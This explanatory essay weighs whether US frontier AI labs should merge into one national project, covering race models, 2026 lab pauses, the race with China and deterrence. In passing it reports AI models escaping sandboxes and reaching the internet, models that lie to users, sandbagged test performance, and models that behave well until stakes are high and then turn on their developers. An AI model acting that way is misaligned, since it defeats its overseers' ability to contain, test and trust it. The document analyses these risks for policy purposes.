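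| What each team knows | µ = 1, e = 1, two teams | µ = 1, e = 1, five teams | µ = 5, e = 0.5, two teams | µ = 5, e = 0.5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but there are exceptions. When capability matters a great deal and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two-team and five-team races are both perfectly safe. When each team knows only its own capability, five teams can be safer than two. In those cases, strong teams take full precautions and only weak ones skimp on them, and the strongest of five teams is seldom weak.

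Frontier labs sell their models and publish test scores, so they know a lot about one another. That puts them closest to the case in which every capability is public, where extra teams always add to the danger. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging groups to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

But the model can't show that a merged project would be safe. Teams in the model skimp on safety only to beat their rivals, so a lone team would take full precautions whatever the values of µ and e. The director of a real project might still skimp because he or she is short of money, overconfident, or under orders from a president to finish by a certain date. The model also leaves out regulators and customers, and each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what its rivals do.

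### What later models change

Economists have since studied races in which companies can respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two companies would slow down without government involvement. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the leading company's AI is ahead of that knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, both hold back until safety catches up, because neither wants to lose its future profits. At risk levels in between, they could do either.

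Faster progress in safety research and more patient companies both make restraint more likely. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that hides its newest system can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing more about rivals made the race more dangerous, so the two models conflict on openness. Real labs release one AI system after another and watch each other closely, which matches the newer model more closely. If that model is right, requiring labs to disclose their internal systems could slow the race without a merger.

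Both companies in that model know how great the danger is, but real labs disagree about it. A company that thinks the risk is low will race even if its rival is frightened.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a quantitative model of a race among several labs. The race covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Labs that finish earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them.

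| Arrangement | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| One speed rule for all three labs | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |

The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between the rows matter more than the percentages. When Gan started from 25% instead, the common speed rule still cut the risk to about 4%.

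In the model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the accumulated risk by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ is how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. For three labs the threshold is 8.3% a month. For one lab it falls to r, or 0.25% a month, the same as under the common speed rule. A merger and a binding rule would therefore slow development equally in this model, and a government would have no safety reason to prefer the merger unless the rule was harder to enforce.

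The row with a 12-month limit may be the most realistic, since a foreign rival would restrict how long any American slowdown could last, with or without a merger. Gan also tested the effect of one lab slowing to the safest common pace by itself. In that case, the other two cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This supports the labs' complaint that slowing down alone achieves much less than slowing down together.

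Some measures could weaken the race without a merger or a speed limit. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the common pace. This is hard to recommend because foreign developers could read the findings too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the Armstrong model with an agreement to share extreme profits. Such an agreement would weaken the race by lowering enmity, since a lab that will receive part of its rival's winnings should mind losing less.

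### Hadshar and Davidson's doubts

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered the merger itself in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, published by Forethought in December 2024. They call it a rough research note. Their main finding is that it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad overall because it would concentrate too much power, but they hold this view loosely. They are firmer that no one should be "very confident that centralizing would be good."

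They accept that one project would probably reduce racing among Western developers, but they doubt the reduction would be large, for three reasons. First, teams inside one project could still race each other. Two groups with different ideas for the next model would compete for chips and the director's attention, and each might play down its own safety problems. This rivalry is probably milder than competition between companies, because a director who controls the chips can tell both teams to stop.

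Their next reason is that competition can also produce a race to the top, in which labs try to outdo each other on safety. Companies have a motive to look for faults in their competitors' systems. They may publish safety research to look more responsible, and they may build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. Merging the companies into one project would remove their scrutiny of each other as well as the pressure to compete.

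Customers can judge some kinds of safety better than others. They will notice if a model deletes their files or lies about its work. They are much less likely to notice the failure that matters most for loss of control, a model that behaves well in everyday use but would act against its developers when the stakes were high.

Readers raised this problem in the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a copy of the note on a discussion forum. One wrote that there had been no race to the top in the previous year, that labs had published little safety research that rivals could use directly in their products, and that some labs had no policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The same reader later pointed out that people, including the reader, had switched to more capable models that "blatantly lie". One of the note's authors agreed that this was some evidence against relying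 on customers, but doubted that an ordinary government project would do much better. The author had also grown more worried about racing since writing the note, and now thought that two projects would probably be better than either one or six.

The third reason is regulation. Hadshar and Davidson argue that supporters should compare a merger with well-regulated competition, and they think the government could control the worst effects of racing. If they are right, the 2026 industry is a poor baseline for judging what a merger would add.

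### What regulated competition could look like

Hadshar and Davidson suggest that companies should need approval from a central body before they train significantly more capable AI. Suppose Congress created such a body and required its approval for any training run that used ten times as much computing as the largest run so far. A lab would submit its test results, security arrangements and plan for monitoring the new model, and outside assessors would check these at the lab. The body could then approve the run, attach conditions or refuse. A refusal would hurt the lab less than a voluntary pause does now, because its rivals would have to meet the same standard.

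The AI Futures Project has outlined a similar system, in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps that risk. Gan reports that the group judged this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

In Gan's model, requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing for safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. Safer development makes speed less dangerous to the labs, so they race faster and lose part of the benefit. Adding a common speed rule lowers the risk to 4%. Regulation that only requires more safety work would therefore leave much of the risk in place.

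The main American agreement so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. The heads of the five main frontier labs and of the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Each company promised internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan expects the accord to do nothing to slow the race, though the audits might lower the risk in other ways.

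Companies could try to police themselves. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, proposed that developers form a jointly owned mutual insurance company to set minimum standards. But Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that labs' voluntary safety measures work in the long term, and a private agreement on speed might raise antitrust problems. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) said that pacing should combine joint action by the labs with government measures that change their incentives, but OpenAI had yet to publish detailed proposals for doing this.

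Supporters of a merger reply that good regulation may not arrive in time. Hadshar and Davidson concede that good regulation is hard to write, especially for a field as young as catastrophic AI risk, and they list this among the main ways they could be wrong. Aschenbrenner makes the same objection. It is a good objection to a detailed rulebook, but it has less force against an approval body, which could examine runs case by case and refuse any that its assessors did not understand.

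A merger would also take time. Somebody would have to settle who owned the project, combine the companies' computer systems, and persuade researchers from rival labs to work for one director. A government too slow or too divided to set up an approval body might also manage a merger badly. Hadshar and Davidson say that good versions of both arrangements depend on the US government doing a good job. Supporters can answer that frightened governments sometimes take drastic steps when they could never have agreed on careful ones. But a merger rushed through in a crisis would be less likely to include the safeguards its supporters want.

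A merger has one clear advantage over rules for separate labs. Under a speed limit, a company that secretly trained a stronger model would gain as much as it would today, so inspectors would have to see how every lab used its chips. In a merged project, one management would control all the chips, and no rival company would be trying to cheat. The better inspectors can monitor data centers, the smaller this advantage is.

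### Each project as another chance of disaster

Several projects might be more dangerous than one even if nobody raced. In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a reader compared building an AGI to drawing from an urn of safe and dangerous systems, with each extra project adding another draw. The reader thought one dangerous AI could do more harm than a safe one could prevent, because killing or threatening people is easier than protecting them. If each project had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the risk would be about 10% with two projects and 23% with five.

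The Armstrong model doesn't cover this danger, because it assumes that only the first AI matters. *To regulate or not* (2019) comes closer with a model in which some teams always develop AI safely and others never do. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins the race.

The 23% figure assumes that the projects' failures are independent. Frontier labs train their models in similar ways and hire from the same pool of researchers, so a flaw in one lab's methods could well exist in all of them. If the labs do share flaws, the combined risk from five of them is lower than 23%. A single project would also take the risk many times, since it would train a series of models. The number of dangerous training runs matters more than the number of organizations, and an approval body could limit those runs while leaving several labs in business.

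The reader anticipated this answer and replied that regulation strict enough to decide who may train which models is itself centralization. One of the note's authors preferred to keep the word for a single project that does all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Their disagreement is partly about words, but under an approval body several companies would still have advanced AI, which matters for the concentration of power.

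The author also offered the opposite argument, that "one good apple saves the bunch". A responsible lab might find a reliable way to control advanced AI and share it. It might show by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, which would alarm every other lab. Or it might show that a company can develop AI safely and still make money, which would leave its rivals with no excuse for not doing the same. With several labs, it is more likely that at least one will succeed.

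The reader gave these achievements a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, and doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. The author suspected that the benefits of extra labs outweighed the drawbacks for now, but that this could easily reverse once AI was superhuman and could design world-ending weapons. On that view, the best number of projects would fall as AI became more dangerous, and a merger that is premature today could make sense later.

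### How the labs behaved in 2026

The events of 2026 tested whether competing labs would stop when their own models alarmed them. In July's Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for risky experiments. OpenAI then found early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the highest level of cyberattack ability in the company's safety framework. It announced its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

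OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Liu (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*) that some of this work had already restarted but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

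OpenAI paused while it was losing ground to Anthropic. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. The pause is evidence that competition does not force a lab to ignore every danger, since a simple theory of racing would predict that a company in this position would cut safety spending. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, gave one reason for the pause in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026): more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. Labs compete for staff as well as customers, and competition for staff gave OpenAI a reason to be cautious.

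But other companies did not join the pause. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report. Both companies were giving some new models to selected partners first and delaying others, but Axios noted that neither was stopping. Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

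Astra came out within weeks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the "Critical" level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that this required stronger safeguards. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11 customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. The stronger safeguards may have been good enough to justify the release, but its speed suggests that the pause delayed OpenAI's most important product only slightly.

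Other labs kept up a similar pace. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 less than a month after Claude Opus 5.5 topped the October ranking.

People at OpenAI seemed to want a slowdown that included their rivals. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that labs might need to slow down as AI automated more research and became harder to monitor. Altman told staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with other labs, but Siddiqui thought agreement would be difficult. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) summarizes how OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models on September 20, after one escaped its sandbox and reached the internet. That pause lasted until October 1.

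Both pauses were short, and both followed incidents. A merger is meant to help in a harder case, where a lab would have to wait many months because of a danger nobody had yet seen. No lab faced that choice in public in 2026, so the year's events are better evidence of how companies respond to accidents than of whether they would give up a lead to prevent one.

Outsiders also had trouble judging the first pause. Liu quotes some users who asked what evidence they could check and others who suspected the pause was marketing. One user wondered whether labs might start citing safety whenever a training run was going badly, since outsiders couldn't tell a safety pause from a failing run. Inspectors with access to the training records could tell the difference, in several labs as well as in one.

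## Would it ease or worsen the race with China?

A merged American project could pause only while it stayed ahead of China. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in their Forethought note, describe how a merger might allow a longer pause. American companies now divide the country's chips among several competing models. A single project could pool them and reach AGI sooner. If Chinese developers kept the same pace, the American lead would grow, and the project could pause for longer without losing it. Hadshar and Davidson think the crucial time to pause would be between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens human survival and safety work is especially valuable.

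This plan is a gamble because it would speed up development before it brought any safety benefit. The dangerous period would arrive earlier, and the project would benefit only if it still had its lead by then and its leaders agreed to use that lead to slow down and work on safety.

Several things could use up the extra lead. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies, and it might innovate less because fewer teams would be trying out their own ideas. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that the government would slow innovation if it overstepped in its dealings with the labs. China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps faster than Washington did. It might also try to hold the American project back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. It would also have more reason to steal the model weights.

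Finally, if a president sells the merger to voters as a way to beat China, the project's director will find it politically hard to announce two years later that work must stop while China continues. Hadshar and Davidson point out that this could happen even if the merger had lengthened the lead.

### An illustrative sum in months

The numbers below are invented, and they show only how these effects could combine.

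| What happens | Months until the US reaches AGI | Months until China does | Months the US can spend on caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs stay separate | 24 | 33 | 9 |
| The US merges them and pools their chips | 18 | 33 | 15 |
| Reorganization and bureaucracy cost 3 months | 21 | 33 | 12 |
| A loss of new ideas costs 2 months | 23 | 33 | 10 |
| China merges its own labs and saves 5 months | 23 | 28 | 5 |
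| Chinese sabotage costs the US 2 months | 25 | 28 | 3 |
| American leaders insist on staying 2 months ahead | 25 | 28 | 1 |

The American project's usable lead grows from 9 months to 15 and then shrinks to 1. China's response makes the biggest difference. If a chip shortage limited the time China saved through its own merger to one month instead of five, the usable lead would be 5 months. If China also attempted no sabotage, it would be 7.

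Separate labs could use the 9 months in the top row for caution only if a rule made all of them wait. Without a rule, the leading company might have only a month. On these numbers, a merger that provokes China gives no more time for caution than an unregulated race. Even if China did nothing and the project's leaders used the whole lead for caution, the merger would gain only one month over a rule for separate labs, because reorganization and lost ideas lose nearly as much time as the pooled chips save.

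However, Barnett and Scher list bureaucracy, along with civilian advisers and public input, among the things that might make a national project less inclined to race.

### How long is the lead now?

The United States has far more computing power than China. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In a study by the research group Epoch AI, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. In another Epoch AI study, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing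 power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker.

China's great advantage is electricity. Its rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap with the US, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). Companies can run less efficient chips if power is cheap, but they still need enough of them.

Chinese models have been much closer to American ones than you would expect from these figures. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), the technology commentator Michael Parekh put the American lead at nine months in late November, up from between three and six. He thinks Chinese companies had kept up by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting others in data centers just outside China, and training their models on the outputs of American ones. That month Washington and the American labs moved to block all three.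 This is one commentator's estimate, but if it is roughly right, the United States has gained several months without merging its labs.

Merging the American labs would matter more if China merged its own first. Suppose five American companies had equal computing power, and together had 25 times as much as all the Chinese labs. If China put all its chips into one project, each American company would have only five times as much computing power as that project. An American merger would restore the 25-to-1 advantage. Chips aren't divided this neatly in reality, since Nvidia has customers in many countries and Chinese labs use its chips too. Still, this is a good reason for the US government to have a merger plan ready, even if it hopes never to use it.

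A project that planned to pause while it was ahead would need to know how long its lead was. Barnett and Scher explain that this is difficult because a Chinese developer could make a model underperform on tests or lock its best abilities behind a password, and no known test can establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. If American leaders believed they were nine months ahead when they were only four months ahead, they would lose the race by pausing for six. Leaders who understood this would pause for less time than their best estimate of the lead allowed.

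### Is China trying to build AGI?

A matching Chinese effort is the largest loss in the calculation, so it matters whether China already has one. The think tank CNAS (2026) found in August that AGI was becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but that it was not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. This fits Chan's testimony to Congress in April.

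Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reached a similar view in October in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race in AI development, and noted that China's public statements did not suggest it wanted to reach superintelligence first. American policy was also inconsistent, since Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

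Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government appears to be. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Public statements are also weak evidence of a government's secret plans. But if China has no national AGI project yet, an American one could persuade its leaders to start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. Hadshar and Davidson also expect a merger would probably intensify the race.

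### How a national project could fail

Barnett and Scher describe a US national project in which the government takes control of frontier AI development, by merging the labs or backing one of them, and tries to prevent other countries from advancing. The project then attempts recursive self-improvement. It may eventually aim for a decisive military advantage, which the United States could use to limit AI development everywhere else.

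They list seven ways in which this could go wrong, roughly in order of when they would happen:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or rogue states get hold of dangerous AI.
3. The project provokes a war.
4. Progress stalls for lack of chips or better methods.
5. The project builds AI with goals that its developers did not intend, and people lose control of it.
6. Superintelligence turns out not to give a decisive military advantage.
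7. Somebody uses the AI to seize power, or the government dares not use it at all.

If the project had a 90% chance of avoiding each of the seven failures, and the failures were independent, it would have a 48% chance of avoiding them all. The 90% is only an illustration, and Barnett and Scher give no such odds. Some failures would also do much more harm than others. If progress stalled, the government would lose its money, but nobody would have built a dangerous AI.

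Barnett and Scher consider the strategy too dangerous to pursue, but they see some benefits in centralization. A government that wanted to halt American AI development would have fewer developers to coordinate. If the project's leaders decided their work was too dangerous, they could switch to designing the technology for enforcing a worldwide halt. But they would have to recognize the danger in time, and rapid development makes problems harder to notice.

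### The Manhattan Trap

People who want to race argue that these dangers are worth accepting because superintelligence would determine who holds power in the world. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that premise for the sake of argument and concludes that it is a reason not to race.

Some researchers find two assumptions behind the case for racing. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, its abilities would have to improve in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival, since a government that did not understand it would have no reason to race.

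Suppose both assumptions are true, and China learns that an American project is a year away from superintelligence. China's nuclear weapons would then protect it for only one more year. Its leaders could wait and accept whatever the United States demands after that, or they could attack American data centers and chip factories while their nuclear weapons still deter a full-scale reply. They might choose cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping the United States would also want to keep the war limited. A single attack could more easily cripple a project that does all its work in a few secure places.

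Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, and none of them works well:

- China might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then the United States would have no Chinese project to beat.
- The United States might hide its progress. But China could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- China might think it could win the race itself, and so see no need to attack. But then the two countries would have to be nearly level, and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

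Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can copy the project's work, the American lead disappears, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

The same assumptions also imply a greater danger from loss of control. An AI system that could defeat a nuclear power's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that country's survival. The sudden leap in ability also makes loss of control more likely, because researchers would have little time to find new safeguards if the ones they had used on weaker systems failed. A race would cut this time further and draw people away from safety research. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is. They add a third danger, that winning the race might destroy the winner's own democracy.

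Their argument won't persuade anyone who rejects its assumptions. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. If he is right, China would have less reason to attack an American project, but the United States would also have less reason to build one in a hurry.

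However, governments act on what they believe, so even a mistaken belief could start a war. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of crisis exercises that RAND ran about AGI. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive responses.

### Would rivals sabotage the project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang later became Meta's AI chief. They propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any country made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks and later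 perhaps with strikes on data centers. Each country would hold back because it expected this response.

If they are right, a US project that openly aimed for dominance would be unlikely to finish. Barnett and Scher think such threats could slow AI development and make loss of control less likely than under a national project. They rate the risk of war as high in both cases.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. To deter a project, a rival must be able to track its progress and damage it. Barnett and Scher point out that the project's security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign governments. Attacking a nuclear-armed country over computer research would also be extremely risky. Rendall and colleagues find such an attack hard to imagine while the research looks harmless, but they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles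 in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Another essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Still, a fair chance of sabotage is enough to affect the case for a merger, because the United States could not count on keeping the months it gained by pooling its chips.

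### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who think a race is dangerous also think it is unavoidable. They see it as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman reply that it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The two games rank the possible outcomes differently, from best to worst:

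- Trust dilemma: both hold back, I race alone, both race, I hold back alone.
- Prisoner's dilemma: I race alone, both hold back, both race, I hold back alone.

Only the top two outcomes swap places. The table shows one country's payoff for each outcome. The trust dilemma payoffs are Katzke and Futerman's, with two swapped to match their text, because their printed table, read in the usual way, has them reversed. The other column uses the same numbers in a different order.

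| Outcome for one country | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 10 | 2 |
| It races alone | 2 | 10 |
| Both countries race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each does better by racing if the other races, but by holding back if the other holds back. The trust dilemma therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries race and one in which neither does. Katzke and Futerman think the trust dilemma fits the race with China because a country that raced alone would still risk war and loss of control over the AI.

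Holding back can be the better choice for either country even if it isn't sure the other will do the same. If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States has an expected payoff of 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Imperfect inspections might easily provide that much confidence.

But the 11% figure depends on how bad losing would be. Suppose American leaders regard Chinese domination as a catastrophe, so that holding back while China races scores −50 instead of 0. Holding back then makes sense only if p is above 86%, so the game is still a trust dilemma but a much harder one to escape.

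According to an email from RAND, its researchers found that the race could play out as a prisoner's dilemma, but that the two governments might also decide that the risks outweighed the benefits of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, added accumulating dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a series of game models and concluded that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation. Whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends largely on how dangerous their leaders think superintelligence is.

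### When a pause would serve both countries

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how dangerous an AI race would have to be for countries to choose to pause. In their model, two countries each decide whether to pause or race. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which hurts both countries equally. Winning safely has a value of 1, and C is the harm from losing control.

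If its rival pauses, a country does best to pause as well when

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1.

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the chance that a racing country's AI stays under control, or 0.85. L is the country's chance of losing if both make the same choice. B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ, where σ stands for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If its rival races, the country should still pause when

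C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues examine, the formulas give these results for two equal countries and for a pair in which the leader has an 88% chance of winning:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Equal countries | One country well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | The leader pauses and the other races |
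| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race | The leader pauses and the other races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

This gives some support to people who want a merger to lengthen the American lead. A country that is well ahead will pause more readily, and if C is above 3.6, both countries pause without needing to trust each other. But if C is between 1.4 and 3.6, only the leader pauses, and the country behind keeps racing to catch up. American leaders who expected this would have to decide whether to risk pausing.

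The results also depend on how each government judges the risk. If both thought racing brought a 1% chance of losing control instead of 15%, C would have to reach 3.8, rather than 1.6, before equal countries would keep to a joint pause. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing the international summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. President Trump's recent statements suggest otherwise. Rendall and colleagues note that in September 2026 he was still saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

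In the model, each country is a single decision-maker that chooses only once. A real government could pause, watch its rival for a few months, and change its mind.

### The racers' reply

Supporters of racing mainly answer that nobody could check whether China was keeping to an agreement, and that losing to China would be worse than the risks of going fast. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in 2025 that stopping unilaterally would give China an enormous advantage. Sarah Kreps goes further in the RAND collection, arguing that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

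On verification, Katzke and Futerman reply that superintelligence would require huge data centers, which satellites can see. Epoch AI's study of Horinger, a major Chinese site, partly supports them, since researchers could estimate the site's computing power from satellite images and public documents. But according to the same study, Horinger probably serves many kinds of users, and its servers can either train large models or run finished ones. These two uses look much alike from above, so inspectors would need access to the chips or their users to tell them apart.

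Each country might also fear that inspectors would learn military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control treaties are rare because it is hard for an inspection to reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing the country to attack. Katzke and Futerman think the problem is manageable for superintelligence if governments keep its training separate from ordinary military computing. They admit that agreements would be harder to enforce if developers could spread training over many sites or needed fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore delay the problem for years, but it probably wouldn't solve it permanently.

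Whether losing the race would be worse than losing control of the technology depends on how likely each outcome is, as well as how bad it would be. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders think a Chinese victory would be at least as bad as losing control, they will race. But if inspections lowered the 20% to 5%, they would choose not to.

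Advocates of racing also have to explain what happens after the United States wins. Aschenbrenner expected it to negotiate a safety agreement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this would require China to let the United States finish first, and then either give in or be defeated without inflicting losses Americans would find unacceptable. The US government would also have to care about safety by then, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

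A national project might help with an agreement with China, because a government with direct control over all the country's frontier AI could promise to stop development and open a single organization to inspectors. But it could do much the same through licensing. And a project with the declared purpose of beating China would make Chinese leaders less likely to believe any American promise to hold back.

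### An international project, or more time to choose

One way to avoid a race is to make China a partner. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational AGI consortium in 2023, and William MacAskill of Forethought discussed the idea in January 2026 in *International AI projects and differential AI development*. Such plans resemble the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an international authority over atomic energy.

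A joint project would make it easier for each government to check on the other, because both would have their own scientists in the project. Neither would lose a lead by waiting, since they would share the results. But both would have to give a rival access to the most powerful technology in the world, and either could use what its scientists learned to start a secret project at home. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and Rendall and colleagues expect some of the same obstacles. They suggest starting with joint safety research, which might succeed even if larger plans failed. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental launch would have endangered both countries.

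Aschenbrenner's coalition would not solve this problem, because it would include allies but exclude China. Barnett and Scher would halt dangerous development first and only then consider a slow international scientific project. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) reject a single developer. In their scenario, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each side could destroy the other's computing power if the agreement broke down.

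RAND has suggested putting off the choice with its "Freedom of Action" strategy, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarized in his newsletter (*Import AI 473*, 2026). RAND compares seven approaches, which range from American dominance and a joint project with China to a worldwide moratorium and faster private development. The best one depends on unknowns such as how soon AI will become too dangerous, whether countries can restrain themselves, and whether one country can gain a decisive military advantage. RAND therefore wants the government to fund safety research, ways to verify agreements, better information about AI at home and abroad, and emergency planning now. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND study, likewise puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or restricting it.

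A government that delays the decision to merge the labs may still be preparing when it needs to act. But a merger would be hard to reverse once the companies had combined their staff and computers, and if it led China to start its own project, splitting the American labs up again would not make China stop.

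## Would a government project guard its models better and take more care?

Supporters of a national project expect the government to guard model weights better than companies do. They also expect public officials to be more careful than executives when an AI system shows signs of danger. A project could do well at one and badly at the other, because the people who protect it from spies don't decide what the researchers build.

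### What a thief would gain

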